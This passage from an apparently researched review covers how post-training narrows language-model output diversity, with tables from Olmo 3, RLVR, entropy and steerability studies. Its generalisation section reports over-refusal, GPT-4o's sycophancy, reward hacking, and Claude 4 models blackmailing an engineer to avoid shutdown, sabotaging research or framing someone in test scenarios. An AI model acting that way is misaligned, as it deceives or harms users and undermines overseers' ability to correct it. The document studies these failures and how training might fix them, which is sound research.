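The real results followed this pattern. Post-trained models produced more usable variety than base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning produced more than those trained with SFT alone. DPO's advantage over SFT on the programming tasks was not statistically significant. Among working programs only, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. Preference training made good answers less varied but so much more common that the total usable variety still rose.

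The advantage may depend on how many samples a user draws. In the example above, if the preference-tuned model could produce only 12 different working programs while the base model kept producing new ones at a constant rate, the base model would catch up after 96 samples. Shypula and colleagues drew 32 programs per task and did not test larger numbers.

They found a similar advantage for preference-tuned models on 100 creative-writing prompts, but this evidence is weaker. GPT-4.1-mini judged both quality and similarity, and each pair's score was the product of the two quality ratings and the difference between the texts. Two stories each rated 0.5 for quality, with a difference of 0.6, score 0.15, while two each rated 0.8, with a difference of 0.4, score 0.26. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the judge's quality ratings, and model judges tend to rate text higher when it resembles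 their own.

### Models more varied than people

Some models' outputs vary more than the human texts they are supposed to match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with a collision ratio, the average similarity between two model outputs divided by the average similarity between two human ones. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates too much variety, or over-dispersion. On programming problems, the median ratios for four small instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before any further fine-tuning, with both Qwen models below 1 and both Gemma models above it.

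Three of the four models gave clearly less varied answers to opinion surveys than people did, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level on surveys but too varied on code, so a model that does well on one test of diversity can do badly on another.

Incorrect programs may account for part of the over-dispersion. The human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to parse as Python, and incorrect programs can differ in ways that correct ones cannot. Counting only correct programs, as Shypula and colleagues' approach suggests, might bring the Qwen models' dispersion closer to the human level or below it.

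### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 similarity measures to 18 models and asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers. Similarity between whole-answer embeddings correlated at only 0.42 with people's ratings of similar meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences. Embedding similarity had no significant relationship with ratings of similar form, which depended more on features such as lists and length.

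The table shows four of the measures. In the middle column, 1 means answers from different models differ no more than answers from a single model, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly chosen answers to any prompt. The last column shows how much models from five developers diverged between 2024 and 2026.

| Measure | Similarity between models | Change in distance, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
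| Whole-answer embeddings | 0.91 | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | 0.81 | +9.6% |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.34 | +1.2% |
| Opening phrases | 0.12 | +85.1% |

Measured by embeddings alone, different models' answers are nearly the same and becoming more alike, but by the other three measures they are becoming less alike. On most measures, each model's own answers became more alike over the same period. Qiu and colleagues used mainly small models whose sizes and designs changed between releases, so the trends cannot be attributed to any one part of training.

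The wording of a prompt can also change how varied a model's answers appear. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request. One, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled an embedding-based measure of variety. But the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. Most of the gain in the embedding-based measure may therefore have come from phrasing.

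Length matters partly because a long answer can contain several ideas. In the set of 750 time metaphors from newer models, 132 answers gave several metaphors instead of one. The effective number of things that time was compared to was 6.2 with these answers included and 1.9 without them. Rewording the request also changed the typical length, to between about three quarters and three times the original, but the poet prompt gave the largest gain in variety with the shortest answers.

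Comparing the diversity of models' answers at a single temperature can also mislead, because the result depends on the temperature chosen. In Shypula and colleagues' programming tests, usable variety was highest at moderate temperatures. The base model looked the most diverse by embeddings, even though very few of its programs worked. Temperature does not explain the whole difference between models, however. West and Potts found that the post-trained models' bias in random numbers persisted after the researchers used temperature to adjust for differences in entropy.

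### People who write with models

A model that gives similar answers could also make people's writing more similar when they use it. An early experiment by Padmakumar and He, first published in 2023, compared essays people wrote with help from a base model and from a model trained on human feedback. According to Shypula and colleagues, the essays written with the feedback-trained model were less diverse. Both groups had help from a language model, so the result suggests that the kind of model affects diversity, not just the presence of an assistant.

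Two studies from 2024, both summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that AI assistance can help individual writers while making the group's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated stories written with AI assistance more highly, but that the stories resembled one another more. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that ChatGPT users produced more ideas, in more detail, than users of another creativity tool, but that their ideas differed less from one user to the next. This comparison does not show which stage of ChatGPT's training, if any, caused the difference.

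In 2026, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argued that the effect grows when many people rely on the same few models, because those models reinforce the dominant styles of writing and reasoning. As an indication of the possible scale, 85% of the newer models' answers that committed to a single metaphor for time used a river. If two writers each asked one of these models for a metaphor and used the first answer, both would write about a river roughly 72% of the time. Whether that is a loss depends on how often they would have chosen a river unaided, a human baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues could not obtain.

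## Which training stage removes the diversity, 2025 to 2026

To find out which training stage narrowed a model's answers, researchers need copies of the model saved after every stage. Few developers release these, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its Olmo models, together with the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all trained from the same base model.

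### Three lines of training

Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. In SFT they learned to imitate about 2.3 million answers, with reasoning included, from two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They then went through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts, without a KL penalty. Models in the Instruct line answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT examples came from more sources, including several OpenAI models. The six models in the RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to RL. They were rewarded for different things, such as passing programming tests or solving maths problems.

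Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from maths and programming to summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the results cover only final answers. Their main measure of semantic diversity was the average distance between embeddings, as in Kirk and colleagues' work. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity disappeared or returned at each stage, in percentage points averaged over the tasks.

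| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for SFT compares that model with the base model, but Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The second round of SFT therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, and DPO then lowered it to 39%. The next table follows the Instruct models in the order of their training and gives diversity at each stage as a share of the base model's.

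| Task | After Think SFT | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 44% | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Contested questions | 25% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 20% | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| Questions that invite a common misconception | 34% | 93% | 45% | 33% |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 38% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

SFT reduced the model's diversity with one dataset and increased it with another, so the method alone cannot explain the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the data, arguing that two teachers with similar training write similar answers, so a model that imitates both learns a narrow range. This is plausible, but they trained no models, and the two SFT datasets differ in more than their number of sources, since only one contains written reasoning. The Instruct model had also been trained on both datasets by the end, and retraining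 a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

The second round of SFT helped much less on stories and contested questions than on summaries. On those two tasks, where users have the most reason to want variety, most of the loss of diversity happened before any preference training.

How much diversity a training stage removes also depends on how much is left when it starts. DPO removed 4 of the 38 points a Think model had left (about 11%) and 23 of the 62 points an Instruct model had left (about 37%). Karouzos and colleagues think DPO had little effect on the Think model because the preferred and rejected answers were both already close to what it usually wrote.

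SFT has no reward to maximise, but its ordinary loss function can still narrow a model. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how. Each update raises the score of the token in the training example and lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example contains the third. The update changes their scores in the ratio −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less likely, although it would also fit. In a large and varied dataset, other examples raise the probability of "tea" again. With only one answer per prompt, little offsets the decrease, and the loss keeps falling until the example's wording has nearly all the probability.

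### Fewer meanings, more words

Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct answers in a set. For K answers, the calculation starts from a K-by-K grid of the similarities between their embeddings, with every entry divided by K. The grid's eigenvalues, λ, add up to one, and they are more even when the answers have less in common. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

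Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Sixteen identical answers score 1, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are zero. Sixteen answers that have zero similarity to each other score 16. Eight copies of one answer and eight of an unrelated one score 2, while fifteen copies of one answer and one unrelated answer score about 1.26.

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On stories it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the finished Think model scored only 1.3. Sixteen answers with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair would score 1.9, so a score of 1.8 does not necessarily mean that a model has about two distinct answers. The Vendi score relies on the same embeddings as the main measure, so its agreement with that measure is not independent confirmation.

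On open-ended tasks, the models' outputs became more varied in vocabulary but less varied in meaning. For stories, the length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express the same content in many different words.

Repetition within each answer probably contributes too. The n-gram metric pools the words of all 16 answers, so a base model that keeps repeating a sentence scores low even if every story has a different plot. Base models are prone to such repetition at low temperatures, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6. At the base model's recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, its n-gram score on stories was 0.36. Post-training may therefore have caused some of the rise to 0.80 only by stopping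 the repetition.

### Answers without the written reasoning

Long written reasoning might lead every sample to the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues began each Think model's reply with an empty reasoning section, which made it answer immediately. On stories, the finished model's embedding distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model. On contested questions, it rose from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.41. Without the reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

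Researchers concluded that the narrowing of a model's answers is in its weights. On this view, training settles which answers the model favours, and reasoning mainly helps it reach them reliably. Removing the reasoning changes how often the model succeeds but does not restore alternative answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* presents this result as holding on every task, but its own figures for summaries contradict that. Without reasoning, diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts (base model 0.35) and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN and Daily Mail articles (base model 0.28). Much of the added diversity may be worthless, because a model acting as judge preferred the Think model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and only 13% without it. An empty reasoning section is also an unusual input for these models, so some of the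 added diversity could be confusion.

### Removed errors and lost good answers

Training can reduce the diversity of a model's answers just by removing wrong ones. To separate this effect from the loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check the result, and measured diversity over all 16 answers and then over the correct ones alone. If diversity falls just as far among the correct answers, the model has lost good alternatives, but if it hardly falls there, most of the lost diversity came from wrong answers.

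IFEval and HumanEval gave nearly opposite results. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable conditions, such as a minimum number of words, and HumanEval tests programming. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model.

| Task | Diversity of all answers | Diversity of correct answers | Share of the fall found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
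| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues' own summary figures are 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths and under 10% for HumanEval. On IFEval, post-training therefore mostly removed answers that met the user's conditions, while on HumanEval it mostly removed programs that did not work.

The HumanEval comparison is rough because the base model's figure comes from a small and probably easy subset of problems. The calculation needs at least two correct answers to a problem, which the base model rarely produced. The same split is impossible for stories because no program can identify the good ones. A model judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's 97% of the time, so training improved the typical story, even though it reduced the effective number of different stories from 6.9 to 2.6.

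Lost variety matters to developers who sample many answers and take a majority vote. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the RL-Zero model's larger gain to the greater variety of its correct answers, although voting also works better when the wrong answers differ.

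The RL-Zero line's 93% is weaker evidence than it appears that RL preserves variety, because most of these models had barely changed. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. One version, trained for longer on code, did improve on HumanEval, from under 2% to 67%. Its diversity across all answers stayed near the base level, but diversity among its correct answers fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

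### Collapse without human raters

None of the Olmo 3 stages that Karouzos and colleagues describe used human comparisons directly. The DPO data combined pairs of answers from stronger and weaker models with pairs that a GPT model had judged, and the RL stage used checked answers. The study therefore cannot measure the effect of human feedback, but it shows that a model can lose most of its variety without being trained directly on human comparisons.

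RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also tests whether training reduces diversity when the reward doesn't favour familiar text, because a program checks the answers. Researchers usually study its effect on variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5%, but its average pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

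Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with few samples, but their starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

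Base models could reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which would inflate their scores. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On a 2024 competition exam, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that this kind of RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones.

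They also tested two possible remedies. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which pulls the model towards the reference model, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a stronger KL penalty did not preserve diversity.

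When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective raises the probability of solving every training problem that the reference model can solve at all. Such losses of coverage must therefore occur because training stops short of that optimum, or because updates on some problems change the model's answers to others.

Imitation had the opposite effect on pass@k. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at both small and large k. Olmo 3's Think SFT also used DeepSeek-R1's answers, yet it removed 62% of the semantic diversity. These results are compatible because a model can solve more problems while answering each in fewer ways. On geometry problems, for example, Think SFT raised pass@16 from 50% to 60% but cut embedding diversity by nearly half.

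### Entropy as the price of reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy during RL and found that it dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened. The relation between entropy H and benchmark performance R fitted a simple curve:

R = −a × e^H + b

Here a and b are fitted constants. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, performance would be 0.33 at an entropy of 1 and would peak at 0.50 at an entropy of zero, since entropy cannot fall any lower. According to Leon Ericsson's blog summary (2025) of the paper, the experiments covered 11 open models and used no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

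Entropy rises or falls depending on which tokens training rewards. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, an entropy of 0.72 bits. If training rewards the common token and the split moves to 90–10, entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If it rewards the rare token and the split moves to 70–30, entropy rises to 0.88 bits. Cui and colleagues proved that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the update to its score. In their runs this covariance was mostly positive, so training mainly reinforced tokens that were already likely.

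Their intervention limited the updates of tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the experiment's code, reports that after entropy levelled off in ordinary training, one version of the intervention kept it more than ten times as high. Average scores on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Reasoning can therefore improve without a near-total loss of entropy.

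Later work questions how general the curve is. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two varied greatly from task to task. It also linked stronger entropy collapse to worse calibration. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argued that Cui and colleagues' estimate of entropy change relies on an unreasonable assumption about the states a model passes through, and that their method holds back some tokens useful for exploration. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a larger entropy bonus slowed the collapse and improved test results. These results suggest that how much entropy a model loses depends heavily on training settings.

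The effect of RL also depends on the SFT that came before. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) followed a model through RL after 5.8 passes over its SFT data. Between steps 50 and 200, pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.176 and pass@1 from 0.085 to 0.020. GRPO learns by comparing the answers in a group, here of eight. At a success rate of 2%, all eight fail about 85% of the time, which leaves the algorithm nothing to learn from. Attributing the whole fall to RL would overlook the contribution of SFT.

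### The overtraining explanation

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argued in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) that the loss of diversity comes mostly from further training on problems the model can already solve. RL typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model samples most.

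Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) over the training problems. The share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so the model had little left to learn from most of the later updates. The table shows the average results on two harder benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
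| 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs gained 0.4 points on a single attempt and lost 4.6 points over 256 attempts.

To test the explanation, they grouped problems by how many of the eight answers were correct and trained a separate model on each group. Training only on problems where all eight answers had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the losses grew with the success rate. Every answer to an all-failed problem is wrong, so the updates that helped worked only by making wrong answers less likely.

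Chen and colleagues, also replying to Yue and colleagues, followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training. More problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite these gains. A fall in pass@256 therefore does not prove that RL taught the model nothing new. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% probability of failing 256 times in a row.

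*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range, because when no sample solves a problem, there is no successful solution to reinforce. It proposes ordering the training problems in a curriculum. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that the limit is less strict, since penalising failures alone extended the range. However, they used only one training set and a 7-billion-parameter model. Yue and colleagues had also left open whether much longer or larger RL runs would eventually produce models that overtake the base model.

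### How much of the blame belongs to RLHF

Human feedback is not necessary for collapse. Olmo 3 lost most of its semantic diversity while being trained to imitate two other models, and RL with checked answers reduced entropy and coverage in many models without any human judgement of quality. Raters' tastes alone cannot explain these cases. But Kirk and colleagues' comparison shows that RLHF can also remove a great deal of variety by itself.

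Human feedback may also have reached Olmo 3 indirectly. OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4, which supplied some of the Instruct line's examples, and DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with reinforcement learning before its outputs were used to train the Think line. A model that imitates a narrow teacher becomes narrow during SFT, even if RL or RLHF originally narrowed the teacher, so the stage at which a model loses diversity is not always the stage that caused the loss. The same uncertainty applied to text-davinci-002.

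This may be one reason why DPO did more of the narrowing in two earlier OLMo models, while SFT did more of it in Tülu 3. O'Mahony and colleagues' contrast between tokens and whole outputs suggests that differences in measurement also contribute. A cleaner test would train a narrow and a broad SFT model on the same preference pairs, and would compare SFT on varied human answers with SFT on the output of one or two chatbots. On current evidence, the choice of SFT data can matter at least as much as preference training. A developer who removed RLHF but kept fine-tuning on the output of a couple of narrow models would probably still get a narrow model.

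## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, 2022 to 2026

Post-training covers only some of the requests a model will receive, and developers rely on the model to apply what it learned to the rest. This can go wrong in two ways. A model may apply a trained habit where it does not fit, as when it refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. It may also fail to apply a behaviour the developer wanted everywhere, as when a model that behaves well in conversation cheats once it can run code or send emails.

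### Habits that spread too far

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, tests for it with questions such as how to kill a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused many of the harmless questions, but fewer when the researchers removed its standard safety instructions. Meta had trained the model with both SFT and RLHF, so the test cannot show which of the two made it overcautious. Text-davinci-002 also overused a learned response, giving stock answers even to very unusual prompts, and it probably picked up that habit through imitation.

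Human feedback is easier to link to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

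Adding a reward can reverse a preference. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1.5 points above correction. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward favours correction by 0.5 points. If the weights are equal, it favours agreement by 0.25 points. At β = 0.1, the first mixture multiplies the reference model's odds of correction over agreement by about 148, and the second multiplies its odds of agreement over correction by about 12.

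OpenAI did not detect the problem before release. It had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

ChatGPT's sycophancy was mainly a fault in the reward, since it appeared in the same kind of ordinary conversations that the ratings came from. Unfamiliar uses may have made it more harmful, because OpenAI noted that people were asking for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

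SFT can cause side effects of this kind without any human comparisons. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 519 answers rewritten in a shorter, plainer style. The median answer length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The model also became about 22 percentage points less likely to include standard risk warnings in answers about securities, although nothing in the training concerned warnings.

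Shorter answers explain most of the drop. When Han set the length of the answers directly, the gap between the original and fine-tuned models was 3 to 5 points at 400 characters or more, and close to zero at 200 or fewer. The fine-tuned model could probably still produce the warnings, but its shorter answers left little room for them. Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of answers about securities, which makes these figures less reliable.

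### Safety training that did not reach agentic tasks

The opposite failure became more important as developers turned chatbots into agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. A model that learned to hack rewards in the company's production training environments also became misaligned in other ways. RLHF on chat-like prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still showed misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks.

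In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, or the safety training had not covered situations of this kind. They concluded that the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data had consisted of conversations without tools. On this view, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in line with its pretraining text, by having the AI behave badly.

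Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character Anthropic had trained. Kutasov and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning improved alignment, which would be surprising if the rewards encouraged blackmail. But that reinforcement learning used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so this result is good evidence against the first explanation and weak evidence against the second. The reward-hacking study shows that training on coding tasks can cause this sort of harm.

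### Which training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after SFT on different data, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The AI faces a dilemma in these scenarios, whereas in the advice data a user faces one and asks the AI what to do.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
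|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Selecting the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was inaccurate in such situations, as reward models often are on unfamiliar text. Adding the reasons for the behaviour to the examples helped much more.

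The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size and gave better results on a broader automated audit. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data, even though the data had the same unfamiliar format.

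A model can also do well on the test scenarios but misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

Small changes to reinforcement learning also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations, without changing the user's request. The model improved slightly faster on the agentic tests, even though the tools were never useful for the request. Perhaps it had learned to treat the presence of tools as a sign that its safety training did not apply, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

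They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably, before it learned to chat. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports conflicting results from a similar attempt. Midtraining is training on documents between pretraining and post-training. Documents about misaligned AI made OpenAI's model worse on closely related tests, but these effects tended to disappear after it was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, training on aligned documents gave about the same scores as training on misaligned ones. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so either result may be specific to its set-up.

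Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models and could not say how the methods scale. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also writing for Anthropic, was less optimistic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is compatible with the earlier results, since most of the methods in the table also failed to carry over fully.

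Fixes seem to generalise better when developers know which failure they are targeting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design post-training for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, whereas Claude 4's blackmail was discovered only after its safety data had been chosen.

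### When more training makes unfamiliar inputs worse

In the Claude experiments, when data was missing, behaviour stayed roughly as it was after pretraining. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately artificial model to show that reinforcement learning can also damage a behaviour the model already had.

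One experiment used a small chat model, Gemma 3 1B, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared in two versions that differed only in a label, A or B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time.

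The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Only Alice earned any reward on these questions, so the model soon answered as Alice every time. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions under label B it fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer, but training had selected Alice, who refuses to answer under label B.

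The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues analysed also applies to whole characters. When two characters do equally well on the training questions, the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other, no matter how differently the two behave on other inputs. A reward computed only on familiar inputs cannot prevent this.

Nobody builds a commercial model this way, and the experiment rewarded correctness without using human preferences. It shows that training can improve performance on one set of tasks while destroying it on another, but not how often that happens naturally.

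### Training towards one side of a value

People often disagree about what a good answer is, so a useful assistant should be able to adopt viewpoints other than its default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training towards one viewpoint weakens this ability. They use "default collapse" to mean that a model nearly always expresses one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. Steerability is how faithfully a model adopts a perspective when asked. A model with a collapsed default could still be fully steerable. For example, it might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch to vegan ones once a user mentions being vegan.

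Their 2,953 questions came from CDEval, a benchmark based on six dimensions of cultural values. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side of a dimension. On uncertainty, for example, the options might be to plan a trip in detail or to leave it open. For each model and method, the researchers trained 12 separate copies, one towards each side of each dimension. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

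In the steering test, the prompt described one side of a question as a principle and instructed the model to answer by it, even against its own inclination. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed each side when instructed to. In a separate recognition test, the prompt described one side and asked only which of the two options expressed it. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 on questions it had not seen. In free-form tests, the model answered in its own words, and another model placed each answer on a seven-point scale.

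| Measure | Before | After SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (4 is balanced, 7 is the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steerability (7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The 50% and the 4.00 are balanced because each average includes runs trained towards both sides. Training shifted the model's stance on a value in general. After SFT, it picked the trained side on 99% of the questions about work and family, topics absent from training. It also argued for that side in its own words, although it had trained only on choosing between two options.

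Steerability collapsed in the multiple-choice test but only weakened in free-form answers. When told to take the opposing side, the final models averaged 5.12 on the free-form scale, compared with 6.28 before training. At one late checkpoint, a model almost always picked the trained option whichever side the prompt requested, yet its written answers still leaned towards the requested side. Relying on the multiple-choice figure of 0.9% alone would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

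### Preference training and disagreement

Dierking and colleagues saw the same two effects with preference training. When they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the default collapsed at every setting of the KL penalty, but a strong penalty preserved much of the model's ability to depart from it. Steerability and recognition both stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

The RLHF results for Llama 3.1 are harder to interpret. The table shows results for three settings at the end of training. Its last column gives the total probability the model assigns to the two letters that stand for the options. This total was above 90% before training.

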